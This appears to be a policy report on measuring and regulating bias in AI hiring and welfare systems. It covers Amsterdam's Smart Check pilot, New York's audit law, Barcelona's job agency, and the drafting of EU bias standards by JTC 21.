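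Firms can also collect evidence after a tool is sold. Article 4a now covers deployers, so ten employers that each have 110 qualified minority applicants could count the tool's mistakes and send the provider only the totals. Together they would have enough cases to detect a five-point gap. The employers would have to volunteer or agree by contract, since the article doesn't oblige them to test. They would also need to use the tool in similar ways, because combining unlike employers can create or hide a gap, as combining departments did at Berkeley. If a total covers only one or two people, someone might be identified from it, which is why Statistics Netherlands withholds its smallest groups.

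A public body could help most by building a shared set of test cases from volunteers who have stated their origin, age and disabilities. It could run each firm's tool on the set and return only the error rates, so no firm would have to collect the sensitive data or pay for its own sample. The body would need to replace the cases regularly, since firms that took the test often enough could learn to pass it without making their tools fairer.

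## Does passing a bias test predict fair results in use?

Even a provider with plenty of data on every group has to test its system before it knows how it will perform in use. The draft bias standard requires tests of the data and the output, but only recommends tests of real-world outcomes. This is reasonable if good results before release predict good results afterwards. The city of Amsterdam had a chance to test this with a welfare system called Smart Check, and it let journalists examine its work.

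### What Amsterdam built

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review story. In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the first check because it wanted fewer investigations, with more of them justified.

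The model scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged scores above 0.56. The developers left out sex, age and nationality and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, describes two problems with these data. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

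The city considered the model fair if every group had the same risk of a groundless investigation. It measured this risk by the "false positive share", the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the total number of people in that group. The table compares this measure with three others for the first version of the model, using Lighthouse Reports' figures.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
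|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants fared about 30% worse. On the measure in the last row, Dutch applicants fared worse, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. A city mainly concerned about wasted investigations could have chosen that measure and concluded that the model was biased against Dutch people.

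### The repair and the pilot

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do, and found the opposite bias, against women and Dutch people.

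The developers then reweighted the training data so that the model learned more from past cases of Western applicants who had needed investigating and non-Western applicants who hadn't, and less from the rest. In tests, this almost removed the gap by nationality. They didn't try to correct other gaps, and the one between full-time parents and other applicants widened. The city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

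In spring and summer 2023, the city ran a live pilot in which a flag from the model could lead to a real investigation. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications.

| | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men, much as before |
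| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city's model passed the test phase after some adjustments. The model then led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. He wanted about another year to test and refine it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. The city then went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions it had also found to be biased.

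### Why the bias may have reversed

The extra investigations are the easiest result to explain. If more than half of a model's training cases deserved investigation, the model will overestimate how many ordinary applicants do. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the cut-off was probably too low, which the city could have corrected.

The unusual training data don't explain why the bias changed direction, and may even have pushed the other way. If p is the share of a group that needs investigating and FPR is its false-positive rate, then:

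false positive share = (1 − p) × FPR

The figures in the first table imply that p was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. If reweighting made the false positive shares equal on data like these, the false-positive rate must still have been almost a third higher for non-Dutch applicants. Few live applicants in either group are likely to need investigating, so the model would then have wrongly flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants. In the pilot, however, it wrongly flagged a larger share of Dutch applicants.

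Several other explanations are plausible. The people who applied in 2023 may have differed from those who applied during the pandemic. The checks may have differed too, since the experts' reviews of earlier cases had no consequences, while investigators in the pilot handled real cases. The developers had also adjusted the model in response to the earlier tests, so its results on similar data probably made it look better than it was.

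Chance is another possible explanation. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would be 12.2%. That gap of 2.2 percentage points would have a 95% margin of error of about 3.1 points, so it could easily be due to chance. If the model had instead wrongly flagged 30% of the men and 36.6% of the women, the gap would be 6.6 points and the margin about 4.6, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The journalists also compared eight pairs of groups, which made it more likely that at least one gap would appear by chance.

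Smart Check is therefore better evidence against relying on a repair than against testing in general. The first round of tests found a serious bias, but the city never used that version on live cases, so nobody knows whether the bias would have appeared in use. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested a different repair, which adjusts a model's cut-offs after training, on data from eight fields, including healthcare and lending. The repair reduced disparity in 9 of the 14 cases where it was large, but increased it in 3 of the 4 where the model had been nearly fair. There were few cases, but the results suggest that a provider should test a repaired model as carefully as a new one.

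### New York's yearly audit

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have an independent auditor check certain automated hiring and promotion tools for bias every year, rather than relying on a single test before release. The audit covers bias by sex and by race or ethnicity. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the tool.

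For a tool that selects people, the law requires the auditor to calculate an "impact ratio", the same ratio used in the four-fifths rule. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's ratio is 40% ÷ 50%, or 0.8. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor calculates this ratio from the share of each group that scores above the median.

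The median may have little to do with how an employer uses the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

Because the law sets no pass mark, an employer could publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool. But many employers know the four-fifths rule and prefer a ratio of at least 0.8.

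In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could use the same software and reach different conclusions about whether the law covers them. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

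The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that figure. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. These employers had a reason to withhold an unfavourable audit, because it could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, while the city's fines are at most $1,500 per violation per day.

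Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, and 53% of them included at least one ratio below 0.8. One audit can contain many ratios, which explains part of the apparent contradiction. They also found that a good ratio could be almost meaningless, because some auditors had used invented applicants with randomly generated scores. The law also allows auditors to pool data from several employers, so an employer could publish an audit that included none of its own applicants.

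Missing information made many of the ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose the tool in the example above also assessed 30 people of unknown sex. If all 30 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 130, and their ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.62. If all 30 were women and the tool selected them, the ratio would rise to 1.08. Under similarly extreme assumptions, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That share fell to 28% under the milder assumption that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the rest.

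### A metric without a pass mark or an inspector

Auditors calculated the ratio differently even though the formula was prescribed. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which should be impossible if every group is compared with the most successful one. Auditors had differed over which groups could serve as the comparison. A European standard that named a metric would therefore also have to specify the comparison group, the cut-off and the treatment of missing data.

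With a pass mark, candidates and employers would have known how to interpret an audit result, but the problem of unpublished audits would have remained. A pass mark could have made that problem worse by giving employers with poor results another reason to decide that the law didn't cover them.

Enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem when they reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to its hotline never reached the right department.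 The city has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

American lenders are a useful comparison, because financial regulators can inspect them without waiting for a complaint. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people in or around the industry, including engineers, lawyers and regulators. Every regulated lender they heard about had a team responsible for preventing discrimination and a procedure for testing models, with closer checks on those that affect customers most. The methods varied widely. The researchers found that lenders did this work mainly because regulators examined them. The interviews don't show whether the tests predicted how customers fared, but they suggest that firms test more consistently when they expect to be inspected.

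The AI Act leaves companies less room to exempt themselves than New York's law does, because it classifies a hiring tool by its intended purpose, regardless of how much weight an employer gives its output. But authorities will still have to check how providers that assess themselves arrived at their figures.

### Fairness can change without a new model

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), a study of Barcelona's public employment agency, shows how much results can change over time. It covers about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022. Employers sent in vacancies, and the agency's analysts searched for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue, then drew up shortlists by hand.

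The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, although there is no record that anyone retrained the system or tried to correct it. The overall shortlisting rate also halved, from about 18% to 9%, which would shrink the gap in points even if women's chances relative to men's stayed the same. But women's relative chances seem to have improved too. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, women's rate rose from roughly 70% of men's to 87%. An auditor using the four-fifths rule would have failed the process in 2017 and passed it in 2022.

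The overall result also hid a difference between full-time and part-time jobs. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for full-time jobs, the agency shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men, a ratio of 0.76, while the rates for part-time jobs were almost equal.

The data contained nothing about candidates' qualifications, so the study can't establish whether the platform, the analysts or differences between candidates caused these gaps. The author works for Eticas, a company that audits AI systems and so has an interest in frequent auditing. The study also had no pre-release test to compare its results with. The Barcelona findings are therefore good evidence that fairness in use changes, but they can't show whether an earlier test would have predicted the changes.

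Tests before release can still be informative. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) describes testing on unseen data as the main way to forecast how a model will perform in use. The forecast is less reliable the more the test data differ from the people the system will be used on. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) adds that early tests rely on assumptions about how people will use a system, and can miss failures that appear only in new settings or after long use. A provider can improve the forecast by testing on data from recent applicants with the cut-off the employer will use.

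### Who should test the outcomes?

Civil society groups want standards to require outcome tests after release. Amsterdam's experience supports their case. The city consulted experts, tested for bias and corrected what it found, but a different bias still appeared in the pilot. Article 72 of the AI Act already requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, so requiring outcome tests would make an existing duty more specific.

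Providers argue that their duty should be limited to what they control. In Barcelona, employers wrote the vacancies, analysts chose the search terms and the shortlists, and employers decided whom to hire. A provider that had to guarantee equal outcomes would be responsible for all of these decisions. It would also lack the evidence because, as Galdón-Clavell notes, the deployer holds much of the data needed for monitoring. Amsterdam avoided this problem only because it had built the system it was using.

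The providers' argument is a good reason not to make them guarantee outcomes, but a weaker reason not to make them help measure outcomes, because providers control more than the algorithm. TalentClue let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody recorded when they did. A provider can decide whether to offer such filters and whether to log their use. It can also give employers a built-in way to count results by group.

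Testing in use also puts people at risk, since applicants in Amsterdam's pilot could face real investigations. A council representing welfare recipients objected to the experiment in March 2022, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. After reweighting the model, the city could have repeated its earlier exercise on new applications, with experts checking the flags and no consequences for applicants. A standard could require such a silent trial after any major repair. It wouldn't show how caseworkers react to the model in practice, but in Amsterdam it might have revealed the new bias before it affected anyone.

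For hiring tools, a standard could divide the work between provider and employer according to what each can observe. The provider would test the tool before sale and state the applicants and cut-offs for which the result holds. Employers would agree by contract to count who reaches the shortlist and who gets an interview. The provider would have to investigate if differences between groups in the shortlist exceeded the tolerance it had set. If the shortlist stayed within that tolerance but the interviews didn't, the recruiters would be the more likely cause.

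## Does the make-up of the committee explain the difficulty?

Whether the bias standard requires outcome tests will depend on who writes it. Campaigners say large technology companies dominate JTC 21, while the Commission says other interests now outnumber industry. If the campaigners are right, company influence might explain why agreement is slow and why the drafts leave so much to providers.

### Who writes the drafts

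Experts join JTC 21 by applying to their national standards body, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. CEN and CENELEC don't pay them. Some work on standards as part of their job at a company, while others give their own time. *Bias baked in* (2025), a study by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that experts typically cover their own travel and hotels. In the working groups, which draft the text, experts speak for themselves or their employers. Only the national delegations vote, and each has to follow the position its national committee has agreed.

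The European Commission funds four organisations to represent interests that might otherwise be absent. Small Business Standards receives an average of €1.65 million a year, ANEC (consumers) €1.37 million, ECOS (the environment) €833,000 and ETUC (workers) €366,000. These sums cover standards on every subject, not just AI. None of the four can vote, but they have influence. Small Business Standards chairs the working group responsible for risk management and quality management, ANEC has experts in every working group, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. ECOS mostly follows the work from a distance.

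### Two counts of the same committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own, mainly from LinkedIn. In January 2025 the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry was still the majority. A year later the Commission told the Ombudsman that industry was not the majority, based on a survey JTC 21 carried out in spring 2025. The table also draws on ETUC's account of that survey.

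| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Searched for people who said online that they were involved, or whom others named | Sent a questionnaire to members and observers |
| People counted | 143, when more than 200 experts were registered | 146 of the 195 who were eligible |
| Result | 55% from companies and consultancies, 16% from academia and think tanks, 9% from civil society | More than half from civil society, public authorities and academia, or independent |
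| Main weakness | Misses people who don't mention their membership online | A quarter didn't answer |

The two results may differ mainly because consultants were counted differently. Corporate Europe Observatory found 54 people from companies and 24 from consultancies, and added them together. If those consultants had called themselves "independent" in the survey, companies would have made up only 38% of the same 143 people. Either choice is defensible, because a consultant may have no client with a stake in the standard or may be working for a company that wants an extra voice. Outsiders can't tell which is true, because consultants don't have to declare their clients.

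The missing answers could also change the result. "More than half" of 146 means at least 74 people from interests other than industry. Taking 74 as the number, those interests would make up 38% of the committee if all 49 people who didn't answer came from industry, and 63% if none of them did. ETUC acknowledges that the sample may not be representative. Data from LinkedIn has a similar problem, since a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has more reason to advertise a seat on JTC 21 than a civil servant does. The Commission can't determine the make-up from its own records, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

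Figures for the national committees are more reliable, because some committees publish their membership, and more relevant to the final vote. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the seats in France and the UK, and 30 of 52 in the Netherlands. Civil society had 4% of the seats in France and two of 89 in the UK. These are only three countries, and a seat doesn't guarantee influence. An officer of one national committee told the researchers that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five did the writing.

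### Has industry held up the work?

The best evidence that companies have delayed a standard comes from the work on quality management. An expert who worked in both JTC 21 and its international counterpart told Corporate Europe Observatory that US technology companies pushed hard for ISO/IEC 42001 to serve as the European standard. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was JTC 21's editor for the subject. According to the study, the dispute delayed the start of work by more than a year.

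But the companies lost, and the quality management standard was still the first to be finished. So their influence doesn't explain why the standards on datasets and bias came last, unless they fought harder over those drafts, and there is no public record of a comparable dispute.

Some of the people interviewed suspected that large companies were delaying on purpose, to keep the work at ISO and IEC. Companies did want more time. Bitkom's *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, a position paper from the German digital industry association, asked for another 24 months before the high-risk requirements applied. But Bitkom also complained that the standards were coming too slowly, so asking for a later deadline does not necessarily mean that a company wanted the standards delayed.

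Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI and will have to use the standards, including Mistral, which makes language models, and Helsing, a defence company. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work*, which summarises the study, reports that implementing a single standard can take 6 to 12 months and that most organisations, especially smaller ones, could not meet the original dates. Late standards therefore hurt companies that were trying to comply.

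An industry association and an investor's policy institute produced the study, so it has an obvious slant. It is also weak evidence of what happens inside JTC 21. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites it for the claim that the committee's members come largely from industry, but the study's interviews with 23 providers can't establish that.

Industry influence may explain the content of the drafts better than their timing. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. A bias standard that lets providers choose their own metric and tolerance fits that preference. Large companies can also send several people. One expert described hearing participants from seven countries make much the same point, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Still, the JRC's experts, who don't sell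 AI, also expected providers to choose their own accuracy thresholds under rules set by the standard, so a committee could avoid specifying a number even without pressure from companies.

### Too many interests, or too little time?

An almost opposite explanation is that JTC 21 includes too many interests to agree quickly. As Smith noted, the committee is unusually large and diverse. White and Larsson (2025), in *Standards development for the EU AI Act*, describe standards as the product of conflict and compromise between interests, so adding interests should mean more to negotiate. They still want more interests represented, particularly academics.

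The quality management standard is a reason to doubt that diversity was the main obstacle. Small firms and consumers both had a say in the text, yet the experts agreed on it unanimously. The national bodies then voted it down, and the national committees in the three countries with published figures had very few members from civil society. Nobody has published the reasons for each country's vote, so this is only one suggestive case.

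Some of the conflict was about procedure. Smith reports heated debates about working methods, participation rules and governance in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*. The small drafting group of October 2025 was an attempt to save time, but it also became a new source of disagreement among the experts.

There is better evidence for a shortage of time and experience. Gornet (2025) interviewed experts from JTC 21 for a doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*. Those from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and people from civil society struggled to find the time and money to take part and were often frustrated. One participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had taken nine months just to get access to the documents, while some of the other experts had worked on standards for twenty years.

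Technical experience didn't solve the problem either. Gornet found that the AI Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused the technical specialists, who were also under pressure to deliver quickly. An engineer may know how to measure error rates but not how large a difference between them a court would accept, and a rights lawyer may have the reverse problem. Both kinds of expert were in short supply, and few people have both kinds of expertise.

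Money alone would probably not be enough. The Commission's evaluation of the standards system found that EU grants offset most of the costs of the four subsidised organisations, but that these organisations still had difficulty with long procedures, the way standards bodies are run, and a lack of awareness and skills.

Confidentiality is a weaker explanation for the delay. CEN-CENELEC keeps drafts private and restricts what participants may reveal about one another, but the same rules apply to committees that finish on time. JTC 21 is more open than most, with a website, a public newsletter and an overview of its projects published in autumn 2024. Secrecy may delay objections, since many people could not read the quality management draft until its enquiry. It also makes every other explanation harder to test. Without the minutes, for example, outsiders cannot check whether company experts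 blocked a bias requirement or nobody proposed one.

### Would a different committee have done better?

JTC 21 wrote all of these standards, so its overall membership can't by itself explain why some took much longer than others. Membership may differ between working groups, but neither count provides public figures for each group.

The order in which the standards progressed fits their subjects better than it fits the make-up of the committee. The standard on quality management, a field with decades of practice, was finished first. The one on logging, which an inspector can check, reached its enquiry months before the one on bias, where the drafters faced conflicting metrics. But the working group on datasets and bias was also badly overloaded, which may have slowed it too.

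*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the technology. Shared methods for evaluating AI are still emerging, and AI is often one component of a larger system that also includes people and organisations. On this account, replacing half the committee would change little. The paper still argues that risk management and reproducible technical checks can give inspectors stable evidence even when much about a model or its data remains uncertain.

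Gornet puts more weight on values. She argues that standards bodies avoid hard normative choices by keeping their texts general, and warned that the trustworthiness framework might largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements. She finished her thesis in March 2025, before JTC 21 split the framework, and the logging draft is more specific than she feared. Her warning applies better to bias, where the provider still makes the main choice. She proposes writing standards for particular uses, so that requirements can depend on the technology and the setting.

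The make-up of the committee therefore seems to be a secondary cause of the delay. It probably influences which compromises the experts reach and certainly affects whether outsiders accept them.

### A complaint based on two rulings

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. It argued that the Commission was letting private bodies prepare rules with legal force without enough openness or balance. The complaint relied on two judgments of the Court of Justice.

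The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), began with a youth centre in Dublin whose floors and ceilings cracked because of faulty stone filling. An Irish court needed to know how to interpret the harmonised standard for such stone. The Court of Justice held that it could answer, because a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private organisation writes it. It noted that the Commission requests such standards, subjects the work to "detailed monitoring" and publishes the reference. A dispute between an AI provider and an authority over a clause in the bias standard can therefore reach the EU's highest court.

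In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, since standards bodies sell these documents. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people should have free access to the law.

The European Commission reads the second ruling narrowly, arguing that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. On that reading, anyone has been able to request EN 18286 since 14 October 2026, but the ruling does not cover the bias draft or the minutes of the meetings that produced it. The Commission says it must refuse access to such papers because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

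This reading is reasonable for drafts, since nobody gains a legal advantage from following one. It is less convincing for lists of members, which CEN and CENELEC don't sell. The European Ombudsman's letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, notes that the Court took no position on whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants.

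Even access to finished standards may not be secure. ISO and IEC responded to the ruling by bringing a court case (T-631/24). According to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025), the case casts doubt on whether the current model can last. ISO and IEC have a large stake in the outcome, since about a third of CEN's standards and four-fifths of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of theirs in 2023.

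### What the Ombudsman decided

In January 2025, the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how CEN and CENELEC produced them. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened inquiry 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025, the European Ombudsman found this hard to reconcile with the case law, put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect its documents.

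In February 2026 the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process and check the finished standards, but maintained that it may not interfere in their technical content. It also rejected the complainant's proposal to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. That requirement would exclude anyone whose company sells AI, which would deprive JTC 21 of much of the expertise it needs.

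This is a good answer on conflicts of interest, but it doesn't address the more modest request to publish who the experts work for. Doing so would exclude nobody and would show whether companies are in the majority, a question on which the Commission has given contradictory answers.

The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of their standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But she stressed that the procedures for designing such important measures should be transparent, and suggested ways for the Commission to encourage the standards bodies to make their procedures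 more transparent.

Both sides can find support in the decision. It clears the Commission of misconduct but doesn't establish that JTC 21 is balanced. The Ombudsman has no power over CEN and CENELEC, and her suggestions don't bind the Commission. The bias draft was already in its public enquiry, so greater openness may come too late to affect it.

### Could the Commission write the rules itself?

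As a fallback, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt "common specifications" if, among other conditions, the standards it requested are late or don't adequately address fundamental rights. Providers that follow the specifications get the same presumption of conformity as they would from harmonised standards. Representatives of the member states vote on the specifications, and the Commission has to repeal them once it cites a harmonised standard that covers the same requirements.

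Common specifications would solve several of the problems that critics see in JTC 21. The Commission wouldn't need the consent of companies or national standards bodies. EU rules on access to documents would apply to its drafts, the finished text would be free, and the European Parliament could question the people responsible. As a fallback, they could also guarantee that providers have something to follow by December 2027, whatever happens in the committee.

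The main objection is that the Commission has few people who could do the work. Only seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21 in February 2026, and checking a standard is much easier than writing one. It could hire consultants, but some of the large consultancies have people on JTC 21. The Commission has already said it won't use one of them, Ernst & Young, to assess the AI standards. Companies also worry about European rules that differ from international practice, and Bitkom wants the standards to draw on existing industry practice wherever possible. Unpaid experts might be less willing to spend years on a draft that the Commission could replace.

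The Commission would still have to make the choices that have held up the committee, including which fairness metric to use and how large a gap is acceptable. It would be more accountable for the answer than JTC 21, but legislators deliberately left that question open, and a limit set by the Commission would probably provoke a bigger political fight than a less visible one in a standard. This may be one reason the Commission has been reluctant to use Article 41.

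In October the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation. Adach (2026) welcomed it in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology. Besides clarifying the fallback, the proposal aims to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times. It would also let interim outputs support conformity, so a provider might be able to rely on part of a standard before the committee had finished the rest. For datasets and bias, providers could then gain a presumption of conformity by using the agreed methods of measurement, while the argument about acceptable gaps continued. But the Parliament and the Council have to approve the proposal first, and they may not do so before the high-risk requirements start to apply.

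## How have other standards bodies handled similar questions?

Face recognition standards already specify how testers should compare groups, but let whoever buys or regulates the system decide how large a gap is acceptable. The Commission's October proposal might allow a similar separation of measurement from limits for datasets and bias. In other areas, standards bodies have published guidance or set pass marks, and one group of health researchers voted on its recommendations. None of these texts gives companies a presumption of conformity with a law like the AI Act, so the people who wrote them had less at stake than JTC 21.

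### Guidance on bias

ISO and IEC began in 2021 with a technical report, TR 24027, which describes bias but doesn't require anyone to address it. CEN-CENELEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023) is the European edition. It groups the causes of bias into human thinking, data and engineering decisions, and explains several fairness metrics, including demographic parity and equal opportunity. Standards bodies can adopt such a text easily because it commits them to little. Singapore Standards eShop's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2026) is an identical edition, issued through the country's biomedical and health committee.

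NIST's *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (SP 1270, 2022) also imposes no duties. It argues that engineers concentrate on statistical bias and neglect two other kinds: systemic bias, which comes from how institutions work, and human bias, which comes from how people think. A CV-sorting tool could have all three if its data included few women, the employer had long promoted men, and recruiters trusted the ranking too readily. Rebalancing the data would address only the first of these problems.

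A later ISO/IEC document, the technical specification TS 12791, contains duties as well as advice. According to its final ballot draft, ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), the provider of a CV-sorting tool would have to:

1. Identify the people whom bias could affect, and document the conditions under which it will evaluate the tool, such as the countries and languages.
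2. Set tolerances for errors before the evaluation, in numbers where they concern the tool's output, and justify them.
3. Document its data sources, including, where appropriate, how well they cover combinations of groups and whether a label stands in for something nobody can observe, as "hired" does for "suitable".
4. Measure data quality separately for each group at risk.
5. Test both the model and the whole system, try extreme inputs for each group at risk, and justify its choice of metrics.
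6. Inform the relevant stakeholders if the tool is less accurate for some groups, and explain why.
7. Set criteria for when to repeat the tests.

The specification contains no limits of its own. Its tolerances also concern "functional correctness", or whether the outputs are right, which can miss differences that applicants care about. The hiring tool in the earlier example makes the right decision for 85% of group A and 88% of group B. It would pass with a tolerance of five points and even seem to serve group B slightly better, although it selects 45% of group A and only 24% of group B. The provider could choose a metric that shows this gap in selection rates, but it could also justify a metric that doesn't show it.

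One of the two more original clauses requires the organisation to name the stakeholders who helped set the acceptance criteria, and requires those stakeholders to say whether they are satisfied with how the system works. This could give applicants a say, but the organisation picks the stakeholders and could consult only its customers.

The other clause requires a company that sells a model or a dataset to disclose certain facts about possible bias. If the law prevents it from disclosing something, it has to state what it is withholding and justify this. A provider that builds on someone else's model would then at least know what information is missing. European drafters could use this idea for general-purpose models, whose training data most providers never see.

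IEEE, an international association of engineers, started work on its own bias standard in 2017 and published it as IEEE 7003-2024 in January 2025 (IEEE, 2025). Users of the standard have to keep a "bias profile", a record of decisions about bias throughout the system's life. The standard also covers how to choose validation data, how to establish and communicate the uses for which a system has been validated, and how to stop people from misreading the system's output. For example, if a provider had validated its tool only on applications for office jobs in Germany, it would have to warn a Spanish hospital that wanted to use it for nursing jobs.

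According to its website, the IEEE working group distinguishes "productive" bias, which a system needs to make useful decisions, from harmful bias. The user decides which biases are harmful and sets the tolerance. The draft European bias standard also calls its main record a bias profile.

These documents give companies a shared vocabulary and a sensible order of work. The IEEE standard is free, and ISO/IEC TS 12791 costs only 135 Swiss francs. But an inspector could use them only to check whether a company had followed the steps. Two companies with identical tools could follow every step and still disagree about whether the tools were acceptable.

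### Why the EU didn't just adopt them

JTC 21 has relied to a large extent on international standards. Its policy is to use international work wherever possible, because this saves time and keeps European rules close to everyone else's, according to an internal dashboard that ETUC published in September 2024. The committee has adopted the international standards on AI terms and on data quality. CEN-CENELEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) is the European edition of TS 12791. None of these adoptions gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

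As an exception, the committee declined to work jointly with ISO and IEC on risk management and trustworthiness, the subjects closest to the Act's purpose. The European Commission likewise rejected the management system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, because of its different concept of risk. In early 2026 CEN and CENELEC still asked national bodies whether to adopt 42001 as an ordinary European standard. ETUC pointed out that it was never meant to become a harmonised one. A company can therefore use 42001 to organise its work but still needs EN 18286 for the presumption of conformity.

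TS 12791 would also have been an awkward harmonised standard. It covers systems that classify things or predict numbers, and has only a short passage on generative AI. That passage recommends the kind of benchmarks that Lum, Anthis and colleagues found to be poor guides to bias in realistic tasks. The specification also lists the law as one possible source of requirements, along with customers' expectations and the organisation's own goals, whereas a harmonised standard has to start from the law.

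Data protection is a further difficulty. If the training data don't record who belongs to an at-risk group but make it possible to tell, TS 12791 requires the organisation to add that information as a separate label. The specification's example is gender in a credit-rating system, and gender is fairly easy to record in Europe. But if the group is an ethnic minority, the provider would be creating sensitive data and would have to meet the six conditions in Article 4a of the AI Act, which an international committee had no reason to address.

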